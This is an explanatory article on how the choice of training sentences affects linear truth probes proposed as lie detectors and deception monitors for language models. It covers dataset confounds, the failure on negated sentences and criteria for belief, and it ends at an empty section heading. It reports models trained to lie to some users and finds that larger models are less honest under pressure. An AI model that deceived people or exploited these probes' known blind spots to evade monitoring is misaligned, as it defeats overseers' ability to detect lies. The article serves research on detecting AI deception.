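# How training sentences are chosen for linear probes of language models

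## What a linear probe learns from its training sentences

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations to find out whether they carry information about some property of the input. In work on large language models, that property is often truth. The probe turns the model's activations on a sentence into a single score, which should be high for true sentences and low for false ones. Researchers have proposed such probes as lie detectors and as monitors for deceptive behaviour, partly because they need little compute and partly because they use the model's internal state, so a monitor does not have to rely on the model's output.

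A linear probe is trained only on example sentences and their labels, so it learns to detect whatever separates the two groups of sentences. That may be truth or another property that correlates with it in those sentences. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight published linear probes for truth, lies and deception, and identifies the composition of their training data as the biggest difference between them.

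### Building a probe

Training starts with a set of labeled sentences, such as "The city of Denver is in the United States" (true) and "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" (false). The researcher runs each sentence through the language model, whose weights stay frozen. The model splits the text into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and computes a vector of numbers for each token at each of its layers. Each of these vectors is called an activation, and it typically has several thousand entries. In work on image recognition, Alain and Bengio (2016) gave the name "probes" to linear classifiers trained on activations, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers because a probe measures the network without changing it.

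The researcher then has to choose a token and a layer. Researchers usually choose the last token because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token can reflect the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used the closing punctuation mark. When they used the final word instead, the main variation in the activations sometimes followed that word, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, chose the layer where the distance between true and false activations was largest relative to the spread within each group. For Llama-3.1-8B, this was layer 12, counting from zero. This procedure uses the same labels as the probe, so a property that merely correlates with truth in the sentences can also influence the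 choice of layer.

What remains is the fitting. A linear probe gives each entry of the activation x a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

The vector of weights w is the probe direction. Logistic regression converts each score into a probability between 0 and 1 and gradually adjusts the weights to make the training labels as probable as possible. For a difference-of-means probe, the researcher calculates the weights directly as w = μ⁺ − μ⁻, where μ⁺ is the average activation of the true sentences and μ⁻ is the average activation of the false ones.

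Marks and Tegmark give a geometric reason for preferring the difference of means. Suppose the activations also carry a feature that varies independently of truth, and that its direction is not at right angles to the truth direction. Logistic regression shifts its weights away from the truth direction to cancel the interference from that feature, while the difference of means still points along the truth direction. Neither method can exclude a feature that varies with the labels.

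### Scoring a probe

The standard test scores the probe on sentences left out of the fitting. When Marks and Tegmark trained and tested on the same dataset, they trained on a random 80% of it and tested on the other 20%. Researchers often report the result as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example, here a true sentence, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. If three true sentences score 5, 3 and 1 and two false ones score 2 and 0, five of the six possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means every true sentence scores higher than every false one, 0.5 is what guessing gives, and a value below 0.5 means false sentences tend to score higher. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require a threshold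 between "true" and "false".

A high score could still reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the model represents, since a flexible enough classifier can memorise almost any labelling. This concern goes back to probes for grammar, the earliest of which Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, dates to 2015. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for memorisation with control tasks, in which every word gets a random tag that a probe can reproduce only by memorising it. Their linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2% on the control task, while a small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity, and the network's narrow gap suggests that memorisation could explain much of its success.

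Bao and colleagues ran a different check on truth probes by replacing the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones. Four types of probe then scored AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals, where all four had scored 1.0 on the trained model. So the separation came from what the model had learned in training, but neither check shows which property separated the statements. A probe that detected common wording instead of truth would pass both, because random labels break the link with wording as well as the link with truth. Belinkov also thought it unclear how to extend control tasks from single words to whole sentences, and wrote that the effect of a probing dataset's composition was "not well studied".

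A useful control has to test a specific alternative explanation for a probe's score. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes separate successful from failed states along a model's chain of reasoning. Success is more common early in the chain, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis still outperform it.

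Testing a probe on a held-out part of the same dataset doesn't show whether it detects truth or another property that correlates with truth. A random split leaves the same correlations in both parts. If every true sentence in the dataset has common wording, a probe that detects common wording will score as well on the held-out part as one that detects truth. A property that correlates with the intended one in this way is called a confound. Collecting ten times as many sentences by the same method would not remove it.

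### An example in two dimensions

Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and the second is +2 for common wording and −2 for rare wording. If a researcher trains a difference-of-means probe on true sentences in common wording, (1, 2), and false sentences in rare wording, (−1, −2), its direction is (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4). Wording gets twice the weight of truth because the two groups are twice as far apart in the second entry.

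A true sentence in rare wording, (1, −2), scores 2 × 1 + 4 × (−2) = −6. The dividing line is at zero, so the probe classes the sentence as false.

Adding true sentences in rare wording, (1, −2), and false ones in common wording, (−1, 2), fixes this by breaking the association. With equal numbers of each kind, the true sentences average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the direction becomes (2, 0) and the same sentence scores 2.

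| Sentence | Activation | Score before balancing, w = (2, 4) | Score after balancing, w = (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, common wording | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| False, rare wording | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| True, rare wording | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| False, common wording | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

Before balancing, the probe has an AUROC of 1 on held-out sentences like the training ones, 0 on the two added kinds alone, and 0.75 on all four kinds together.

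Adding a few sentences would not have been enough. If a share q of the true sentences have common wording and the same share of the false ones have rare wording, the true sentence in rare wording scores 10 − 16q, which is positive only when q is below 0.625. More than a third of the training set therefore has to go against the association between truth and common wording. Logistic regression with no penalty on large weights, by contrast, settles on the truth axis as long as each of the four kinds of sentence occurs at all. In practice researchers usually add such a penalty, and then the proportions matter again. In either case, balancing removes only one confound. If all the true sentences were also shorter than the false ones, length would still fit the labels.

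One could instead delete the wording axis by hand. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tries something similar on real activations, by choosing which of their main axes of variation a deception probe can use. It is hard to know which axes to keep without examples from the setting where the probe will be used, and a language model judge only partly succeeded in identifying them.

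### Two labels, one probe

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a small game with a complete confound of this kind. A prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The task prescribes the true bit for an ally and the opposite bit for a rival. On ally trials the true bit and the prescribed answer are always equal, so fitting a "truth probe" and a "prescribed-answer probe" on those trials gives the same weights. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the prescribed answer is one minus its AUROC for truth.

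The choice of training sentences can greatly change a probe's score. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reward until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. Across three training runs, a truth probe fitted on ally trials then scored an average of 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer, while probes fitted on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations. The information was therefore still there, though a reader could easily take the low score as a sign that the model had stopped representing the truth. The result gives little evidence of whether the model used that information. The probes fitted on both kinds of trial also had about twice as many training examples, and the bit they were fitted to detect appears in the prompt, so they may be detecting a retained copy of the input.

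A second experiment, on Llama-3.1-8B, is relevant to held-out testing. Jayabahu scored two probes on the same version of the prompt. One had been fitted on that version and the other on a reference version. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. The experiment used a single artificial game with one-character answers, but the argument about equal labels does not depend on the game.

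### Truth in the world, belief and output

The label "true" can stand for different things. A truth label is the researcher's marking of a sentence as true or false in the world, usually based on an atlas, a dictionary or a database. The model's belief is what it takes to be true, and its output is what it states on a given occasion. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures accuracy by comparing the model's belief with the world, and honesty by comparing its statement with its belief. The paper defines a lie as a statement that departs from the belief, made with the intent that the listener accept it.

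Imagine a model that wrongly takes Sydney to be the capital of Australia, and the sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia".

| Occasion | Truth label | Model's belief | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral question | False | True | Affirms the sentence |
| Pressure from a user who wants to hear "Canberra" | False | True | Denies the sentence |

Suppose a model believes a false sentence. When asked neutrally, it affirms the sentence, which is an honest mistake. Under pressure it denies the sentence, which is correct but could count as a lie because the model doesn't believe what it is saying. A perfect detector of truth would give the sentence a low score both times, and a perfect detector of belief would give it a high score both times. A detector of the model's own answer would give it a high score the first time and a low score the second. All three would agree on a true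 sentence that the model believes and affirms.

Ren and colleagues found that, across 27 models available by early 2025, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but less honest. Training compute had a rank correlation of about 0.87 with accuracy and about −0.60 with honesty.

Truth labels come from outside the model, so a researcher who wants to talk about belief needs a knowledge check, a test of whether the model knows the fact in the sentence. Ren and colleagues ask about each fact three times in neutral terms, add two indirect yes-or-no questions, and record "no belief" if the answers conflict. Such a check removes sentences whose truth label would misstate the model's belief. But once the researcher has discarded everything the model gets wrong, truth and belief agree on every remaining sentence, and by Jayabahu's argument the fitted probe could equally be called a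 truth probe or a belief probe. Only sentences the model gets wrong can distinguish truth from belief. Output raises a further difficulty, because a sentence that a researcher wrote and the model only processed is not the model's statement, unlike on-policy text, which the model generated.

### Three questions for any training set

Anyone who wants to know what a truth probe detects therefore has to ask three things about its training data:

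- Which sentences did the researchers use, who or what wrote them, and what did the labels mark?
- What knowledge check, if any, did the researchers run on the facts in those sentences?
- Which properties other than the intended one fit the labels equally well?

It is hard to rule out fully that a probe has learned another property that coincides with truth in its training sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that researchers need settled, unambiguous facts to label sentences, and that for such facts, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online or accepted by scientists. They expect some of these coincidences to be far harder to remove than others. Researchers can easily add negated sentences, whose absence made one early truth probe fail, but it is close to impossible to find true sentences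 that scientists reject and that a researcher can still label with confidence.

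## The True-False dataset and its failure on negated sentences

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) presented the early truth probe that failed on negated sentences. They reasoned that a language model needs some internal representation of truth to predict text well, because different text tends to follow true and false sentences. For example, text after "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to add that this is an old misconception, while text after "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to move on to the other planets. If the model represents this difference, a classifier should be able to recover it from the activations.

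### Building the dataset

To train such a classifier, Azaria and Mitchell needed sentences that were clearly true or false, were based on information in the model's training data, and covered several unrelated topics. They found no suitable dataset, so they wrote the True-False dataset. It has 6,084 sentences on six topics, and roughly half are true. Other researchers later reused its true sentences to train probes for dishonesty.

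For five of the topics, Azaria and Mitchell started from a published table. For example, a table of the chemical elements gives hydrogen's atomic number as 1, which yields the true sentence "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". To make a false sentence, they took the value from another row at random, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". If that row contained the same value, they picked another row.

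For the sixth topic, scientific facts, Azaria and Mitchell used ChatGPT instead of a table. They asked it for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each, so "The sky is often cloudy when it's going to rain" became "The sky is often clear when it's going to rain". Two people checked the sentences, and Azaria and Mitchell removed 48 facts that at least one checker had questioned.

Random swaps produce some odd falsehoods, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", an example from *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025). Hardly anyone would write this, so a classifier could reject it as implausible without any information about whether it is true. Servedio and colleagues also point out that some properties have far fewer possible values than others. An element's standard state can only be solid, liquid or gas, while a city could be in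 any of many countries, so the sentences are not equally hard to judge.

### The classifier and its accuracy

Azaria and Mitchell ran the sentences through two open models from Meta, OPT-6.7b and Llama-2-7b, and recorded the activations at five of the 32 layers. Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Unlike a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of an activation's entries, it could also combine them nonlinearly. The difference may not matter much on this dataset. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (*LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, 2025) trained both kinds of classifier on the same sentences with the newer Llama-3.1-8B, and both reached an AUROC of at least 0.96.

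Azaria and Mitchell trained the classifier on five topics, measured its accuracy on the sixth, and repeated this for each topic. This is a harder test than a random split, since a cue that works only for cities doesn't help with animals. But the classifier can still rely on a cue that all six topics share.

| Topic | Source of the facts | Sentences | Accuracy, OPT-6.7b (layer 20) | Accuracy, Llama-2-7b (layer 16) |
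|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | SimpleMaps | 1,458 | 81% | 92% |
| Inventions | Wikipedia's list of inventors | 876 | 73% | 89% |
| Chemical elements | PubChem | 930 | 62% | 69% |
| Animals | National Geographic Kids | 1,008 | 61% | 78% |
| Companies | Forbes Global 2000, top 200 | 1,200 | 81% | 87% |
| Scientific facts | ChatGPT | 612 | 68% | 83% |

Average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama-2-7b at the best of the five layers, as judged by the same test results. At the worst layer, the averages were 64% and 71%. Guessing would give about 50%.

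Azaria and Mitchell also trained the same network on sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model. With these vectors, the network averaged only 54% accuracy on the held-out topics. BERT's vectors should also carry simple cues of wording, so those cues are unlikely to explain the whole result. When they shuffled the truth labels, the network fitted 62.5% of its training sentences, compared with 86.4% for the real labels. Like the control tasks for grammar probes, this test limits how much memorisation can explain but doesn't identify the property the network detected.

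### Whether the models knew the facts

Azaria and Mitchell required the facts to be in the models' training data, but they relied on the facts being well documented and report no check that the models knew each one. Accuracy was low for elements and animals, and they conjectured that the models had seen less text about these topics than about cities and companies. That may be right, but accuracy would also be low if the classifier transferred badly to elements and animals, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

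As a baseline for their classifier, Azaria and Mitchell asked OPT-6.7b whether the sentences were true. Its accuracy never exceeded 52% without examples, and averaged 54% with three or five labeled examples. They concluded that the model's activations contain information that is not reflected in its answers. But this also means the answers provide almost no independent evidence that this model had learned the facts. A completion test, such as checking whether the model continues "Oranjestad is a city in" with "Aruba", might have worked better, but they report none.

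Servedio and colleagues later added a check of roughly this kind. They first repeated the original experiment and got almost the same averages. They then used perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. For each fact, they calculated the perplexity of the sentence with every value the table listed for that property, and kept the fact only if the true version was among the lowest tenth. To make the false sentence, they sampled from the values that gave a perplexity at most 10% higher than the true version's. This removed most of the absurd sentences, such as those about flying zebras.

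For Llama-2-7b, the new dataset has 1,570 sentences, compared with 5,472 on the same five topics in the original. At layer 16, classifiers trained on the original sentences averaged 83% accuracy on those sentences and 74% on the new ones. For animals, accuracy fell from 79% to 58%, although only 116 animal sentences were left. Removing facts that a model doesn't know should make the task easier, so the fall suggests that the classifiers had benefited from implausible falsehoods in the original dataset, though they could still separate many of the new true and false sentences.

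Perplexity is an imperfect knowledge check. Servedio and colleagues found that some values got a low perplexity whatever the subject of the sentence was, so a true sentence could pass because it ends in a common phrase. They also cite evidence that models often assign similar perplexities to text from their training data and to other text.

### The retest with negated sentences

Azaria and Mitchell first posted their paper in April 2023. About two months later, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann published a retest, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They noticed that the dataset contained few negations or other logical combinations of sentences. A classifier that detects truth should handle "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as well as "The earth orbits the sun".

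Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the classifier for LLaMA-30b, a larger Meta model with 60 layers. They used layers 52, 56 and 60, and added 10,000 sentences about capitals that Azaria and Mitchell had supplied. For each topic and layer, they trained ten classifiers and kept the most accurate. They then negated some of the scientific facts and company sentences. About half of the negated sentences were true.

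In the first test, the classifiers were trained only on affirmative sentences about other topics. In the second, Levinstein and Herrmann trained them on all the affirmative sentences, including those whose negations were in the test set, and on negated sentences from the other topic. For example, the classifier tested on negated facts was trained on 550 negated sentences about companies.

| Test sentences | Training sentences | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
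|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Affirmative, other topics | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Negated facts | Affirmative, other topics | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Negated facts | All affirmative, plus negated companies | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies | Affirmative, other topics | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Negated companies | Affirmative, other topics | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
| Negated companies | All affirmative, plus negated facts | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

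Without negated training sentences, five of the six accuracies were below 50%. Adding them raised accuracy to between 53% and 63%, still well below the results on affirmative sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein later summarised the result for common facts as a fall from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, although the lowest figure was 37%.

A misplaced threshold alone could explain an accuracy of 50%, but not one of 37%. A classifier that ranked true negated sentences above false ones but had a misplaced threshold might call all of them true or all of them false. It would still be right about half the time, because about half are true. To score clearly below that, it has to label more false sentences than true ones as true. The ranking was therefore partly inverted, at least around the threshold.

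Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original classifiers had probably learned a confound. One of their candidates is "true and contains no negation". A perfect detector of that property would label every negated sentence false and score about 50%. A classifier that ignored the word "not" would label each negated sentence the same as its affirmative version and score only about 17% to 19%. The observed accuracy of 37% to 41% lies between these two cases, so the results don't show exactly what the classifiers detected.

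Azaria and Mitchell's examples could not have exposed the problem. They compared about 14 hand-picked statements (the table lists a few more), and two contain a negation: "Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress". Both are false, and the classifier correctly gave them low scores, but a classifier that detected only true statements without a negation would also have scored them low.

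There are several reasons to interpret the second test cautiously. The 550 negated company sentences made up only about 3% of the training set, which also contained more than 16,000 affirmative sentences. A few counterexamples may not be enough to break an association, as the two-dimensional example above illustrates. Training on the affirmative versions of the test sentences may even have hurt, since a classifier that had learned to accept "The earth orbits the sun" might also accept its negation, which has very similar wording. Levinstein and Herrmann expected that more negated sentences would probably produce better probes.

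Another weakness of the retest is that it covered only the last nine layers of a 60-layer model. When Levinstein and Herrmann posted a short version of the paper, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, on an online forum, one reader objected that middle layers tend to carry more abstract information than late ones. Another reported that the best layer for Llama-3.3-70B had been 22 out of 80, and recommended averaging the scores over all tokens. These comments are weak evidence, but Azaria and Mitchell's results for Llama-2-7b were also better at the middle layer (83%) than at the last (71%). The retest shows that the published method failed at the layers tested, but leaves open whether a probe at an earlier layer would have failed as badly.

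It also doesn't show whether the classifier or the model is at fault. The classifier may have learned the wrong property even though the model separates true from false negations well, much as Jayabahu's truth probes failed on activations that still contained the answer. Or the model itself may separate such sentences less well. Haller and colleagues tried to test the second possibility by both training and testing new classifiers on altered sentences. They negated sentences, added typos, changed the word order and translated them into French and Spanish. The AUROC fell as the altered sentences became more improbable under the model, for linear and non-linear classifiers alike. They concluded that the model's representation of truth is itself brittle. Their slope combines all the alterations, so it doesn't show how much of the failure on negations comes from the model. Marks and Tegmark offer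 a geometric account of that failure, based on matched affirmative and negated statements about cities.

### Which sentences a researcher can use

In their later paper on standards for belief, Herrmann and Levinstein give two conditions for choosing a sentence. The researcher must know whether the sentence is true, and must be highly confident that the model, given its training data, has or should have a true belief about it.

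The rule follows from the principle of charity, which Herrmann and Levinstein take from the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis. If someone speaking an unknown language says the same phrase whenever it rains, you can guess that the phrase is about rain, but only if you assume that the speaker can tell when it is raining. Without some such assumption, the phrase could mean anything. You wouldn't start with a subject like monetary policy, where the speaker could easily be wrong. Similarly, a researcher can match a pattern of activations to a model's beliefs only by starting with sentences where it is safe to guess what the model believes.

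Lewis's version of the principle also allows for errors that anyone with the same evidence would make. Herrmann and Levinstein consider a similar standard, which would only require a model's beliefs to be reasonable given its training data. They reject it mainly because it is much harder to test whether a belief is reasonable than whether it is true. They also want beliefs to explain why models perform well, and true beliefs do that better than merely reasonable ones. They allow that the looser standard might suit models trained on specially chosen text, which could hold beliefs that are reasonable but false.

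The rule excludes many sentences, including "Humans have free will" and "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", because experts disagree about them. It also excludes forecasts, such as the claim that climate change will cause a global recession by 2050, because nobody can label them yet. Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier paper adds "France is hexagonal", which is too vague to label, and a claim about Caesar's motives for invading Gaul. Yet these are often the kinds of questions on which people would most like to know what a model believes.

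That leaves settled facts, where truth coincides with other properties because of how researchers find the facts. Researchers need a reliable source to label a sentence, so the true sentences are easy to verify online. They also look for facts that appear often in ordinary text, to be confident that the model knows them, so the true sentences tend to be widely believed.

Common misconceptions are false but widely believed, so they could help to distinguish truth from popular opinion. But a model trained on popular text may share the misconception, in which case the second half of the rule fails. Labeling errors add to the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann found "Humans have five senses: sight, smell, hearing, taste, and touch" among the scientific facts, although it is not clearly true. If it is labeled true, a probe that detects common belief fits the label better than one that detects truth.

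The second half of the rule is also weaker than it may look, because it assumes what the model learned in training instead of checking what it knows. It is reasonable to expect a large model to know that Paris is in France, but less obvious that OPT-6.7b knew which group of the periodic table indium belongs to, or where each of 200 large companies has its headquarters. If the model has no belief about a sentence, training on its label pushes the probe towards whatever else separates the true sentences from the false ones. If the model has a false belief, the label trains the probe to contradict that belief. The rule on its own can't identify these cases, but a check such as Ren and colleagues' repeated questions can find at least some of them.

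### Four criteria for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling an internal representation a belief: accuracy on settled facts, coherence, uniformity and use. They use "representation" to mean a pattern of activations that a probe or another method can decode, and a representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree. Azaria and Mitchell's test measures accuracy by comparing the decoded verdicts with the truth labels. Herrmann and Levinstein add the other three criteria because so many other properties also fit those labels.

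Coherence means that a probe's verdicts should be consistent with each other. "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" should get the same score when its two halves are swapped, and a sentence and its negation should get opposite verdicts. The negation retest tested this and revealed a failure that high accuracy on affirmative sentences had hidden. Researchers can also test coherence without truth labels. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer should not be confident both that it is even and that it is odd. Coherence alone is too weak a requirement, however. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that properties such as "true and easily verified" can meet the same formal conditions, and in 2023 they found that a label-free probe based on coherence did hardly better than chance.

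Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. One test is to train a probe on sentences about cities and apply it unchanged to sentences about numbers. If the model used the same direction for both subjects but with the signs reversed, that would count as two methods, and the representation would fail uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein describe Azaria and Mitchell as relying on accuracy alone. That seems slightly unfair, since holding out a topic is already a modest test of uniformity. Probes on OPT-6.7b scored between 61% and 81% depending on the topic, which would be a partial pass.

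None of this shows that the model uses the information. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of a person who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and reversing his predictions. The resulting forecasts are excellent and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they are not his beliefs, and he buys shares according to his own bad predictions. Similarly, a probe is trained to turn the activations into correct labels, and it may do so in a way that has nothing to do with how the model produces its answers.

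The criterion of use is meant to rule this out. Suppose a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. A researcher could shift the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the "false" end of the probe direction. If the model then recommends the newspaper, this is some evidence that the representation guides its answers. A single case would prove little, because a large enough change to the activations could disrupt the model in other ways, so Herrmann and Levinstein look for a systematic decline in performance across many such cases.

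Levinstein and Herrmann developed these criteria partly from the work of Jacqueline Harding, who in 2023 proposed three conditions for saying that a language model represents a grammatical property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use them for its task, and they must be able to misrepresent the property. Levinstein and Herrmann applied these conditions to belief in their 2023 paper. In their later paper, they replace information with accuracy and keep the name "use" for the second condition. They drop misrepresentation as a separate condition because anything that marks sentences as true or false can mark one wrongly. Coherence and uniformity have no counterpart in Harding's list, since a grammatical property such as being plural doesn't have to obey the laws of logic or apply to every subject.

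Use is also harder to test for belief than for grammar. If a researcher changes the representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" where it would have predicted "are". Belief allows no equally simple prediction, because a model that aims to inform and a model that aims to deceive would both benefit from true beliefs but would say different things. A researcher therefore needs some idea of what the model is trying to achieve to predict how a change in belief should affect its output.

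### The objection to uniformity

Uniformity seems different from the other criteria, because a model could track truth one way for geography and another for arithmetic, and use both successfully. It would seem odd to deny that such a model has beliefs because researchers find them inconvenient to read. Many theories of belief don't require any particular internal representation, let alone a single one for every subject.

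Herrmann and Levinstein largely accept the description. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement and say that a model with a piecemeal system would still have beliefs in some sense. But they say their criteria are for people who want to read beliefs from activations. Saying that the model has a representation of truth would not help researchers who had no way to predict where to look for each new sentence. They add that uniformity doesn't have to mean a single direction at a single layer. Marks and Tegmark found that probes for logically more complex sentences work better at later layers. If researchers had a theory that predicted the right layer for each kind of sentence, the procedure could count as uniform.

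This answer works for probes but less well for belief. A model could fail the criterion today and pass it once someone invents a better method, even if its weights stay the same. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the requirement stays the same and only the ways of meeting it change. Even so, a failure of uniformity is better evidence about the limits of current probes than about whether the model has beliefs.

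People build truth probes to classify sentences whose truth nobody knows yet. This depends on the model representing truth the same way in those sentences as in the training sentences. Researchers can test this only on subjects where they already have labels, so they would have to assume it for free will, Keynesian economics and forecasts.

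## Curated city, translation and number statements

Marks and Tegmark responded to the failure on negated sentences with new datasets of simple statements about cities, Spanish words and numbers, including negated versions. They wanted to know whether a model represents truth in the same way across subjects and sentence structures, so they gave each dataset a single topic and template and varied these between datasets. They used "truth" to mean only whether a factual statement is correct, which excludes opinions and falsehoods that a user has asked for.

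### How they chose the statements

| Dataset | Example | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | "The city of Baghdad is in China" (false) | 1,496 |
| Negated cities | "The city of Beijing is not in China" (false) | 1,496 |
| Translations | "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" (false) | 354 |
| Negated translations | "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'" (true) | 354 |
| Larger than | "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" (false) | 1,980 |
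| Smaller than | "Eighty-eight is smaller than ninety-five" (true) | 1,980 |
| Conjunctions | "It is the case both that [city statement] and that [city statement]" | 1,500 |
| Disjunctions | "It is the case either that [city statement] or that [city statement]" | 1,500 |

Marks and Tegmark took cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants from GeoNames, a geographical database, and dropped city-states and cities that share a name. For each remaining city they wrote one true and one false statement. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements, because otherwise a probe could have learned that statements ending in "China", which has many large cities, are usually true. For the translations, Marks, who speaks Spanish, deleted words with more than one reasonable translation.

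The number statements use the 45 numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine that are not multiples of ten, and every ordered pair of different numbers appears once (45 × 44 = 1,980). In the "larger than" dataset, a statement is true exactly when the bigger number comes first. In the "smaller than" dataset, it is true when the bigger number comes second. The order of the numbers is therefore completely confounded with truth unless a probe is trained on both datasets.

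Marks and Tegmark balanced the compound statements so that half were true. If each part of a conjunction were true half the time, independently of the other, only a quarter of the conjunctions would be true. They therefore kept the parts independent but made each one true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71. For disjunctions, they made each part false with the same probability.

"The Geometry of Truth" also tests its probes on three messier datasets from earlier work, including Azaria and Mitchell's company sentences and about 32,000 factual claims such as "Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish". Some of these sentences, such as "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", are hard to label as true or false. Even some curated statements can be disputed. One example labeled true places Sevastopol in Ukraine, although Russia has controlled and claimed the city since 2014.

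### Evidence that the models knew the facts

Marks and Tegmark chose statements that their models were "very likely to understand", but they do not report testing whether the models knew each fact. Their best evidence is the correlation between the truth labels and the probabilities that Llama-2-70B, the largest of their three models, assigned to the statements. It was 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for translations. This evidence is indirect, but a model without information about where the cities are would be unlikely to assign higher probabilities to the true statements.

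This is a little like a completion test applied to whole datasets. It doesn't identify which statements the model gets wrong, and it shows little about what the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters knew. Marks and Tegmark also asked the models directly whether statements were true, with labeled examples in the prompt. They call the result a "surprisingly weak baseline", so the answers add little evidence of knowledge.

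### The "likely" dataset

When truth and probability are highly correlated, a truth probe may simply detect probable text. To test this, Marks and Tegmark built a dataset called "likely", which labels text by probability instead of truth. They had the older LLaMA-13B generate 10,000 pieces of text of up to 100 tokens. The last token is either the model's most probable choice or its 100th most probable choice, and the label marks which. Most of the texts make no claim that could be true or false. One describes a market report on knitwear and breaks off after "This study covers the latent demand outlook for".

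The negated datasets also help test whether a probe tracks truth or probability, because true statements in them tend to be less probable. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the statement false. The correlation between truth and probability was −0.63 for negated cities and −0.89 for negated translations. A commenter on the online forum post *How well do truth probes generalise* recommended the negated datasets for this purpose and noted that truth probes often still work on them.

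Probes trained on "likely" classified the translation statements accurately, but did worse than chance on datasets where probable statements tend to be false. They succeeded and failed roughly where a detector of probability should. Failure on every dataset would have been less informative, because it could have been due to poor transfer from the "likely" texts, which look nothing like the city statements. Probes trained on truth labels generalised better, so the models must represent something relevant to truth beyond how plausible a text is.

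The control rules out only this confound. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their statements still can't separate being true from being widely believed or easy to verify.

### Transfer and model size

In the main experiment, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on one or two datasets and tested them on all the others. On the two larger models, the probes often transferred very well. Those trained on both kinds of number comparison classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly with each of three training methods. This is some of their best evidence for a general representation of truth, because it is hard to think of a superficial cue that "sixty-one is larger than fifty-four" shares with a correct translation.

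Adding opposite statements to the training set also helped. When negated city statements were added to the original city statements, most of the improvement was on negated translations, so the probe had learned to handle "not" on another subject. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also improved average accuracy, even though none of the other datasets compares numbers.

Probes generalised better on larger models. A model could know many facts and still represent truth differently for each subject, so greater knowledge alone doesn't explain this. Plots of the activations along their main axes of variation suggest that larger models represent truth more consistently. In the 7B model, number statements cluster by superficial features such as whether they contain "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separate, but in opposite directions for "larger than"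 and "smaller than", as they would if the main variation followed the order of the numbers. In the 70B model, they separate in the same direction for both kinds of statement.

A similar change happens across the layers of the 13B model. In early layers, the direction that separates true from false statements about cities is opposite to the one for negated statements about cities. The two directions are at right angles in the middle layers and align in later ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest that early layers represent something like "close association", which connects Beijing with China whether or not the sentence contains "not". Such a feature correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones.

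### Shifting the activations

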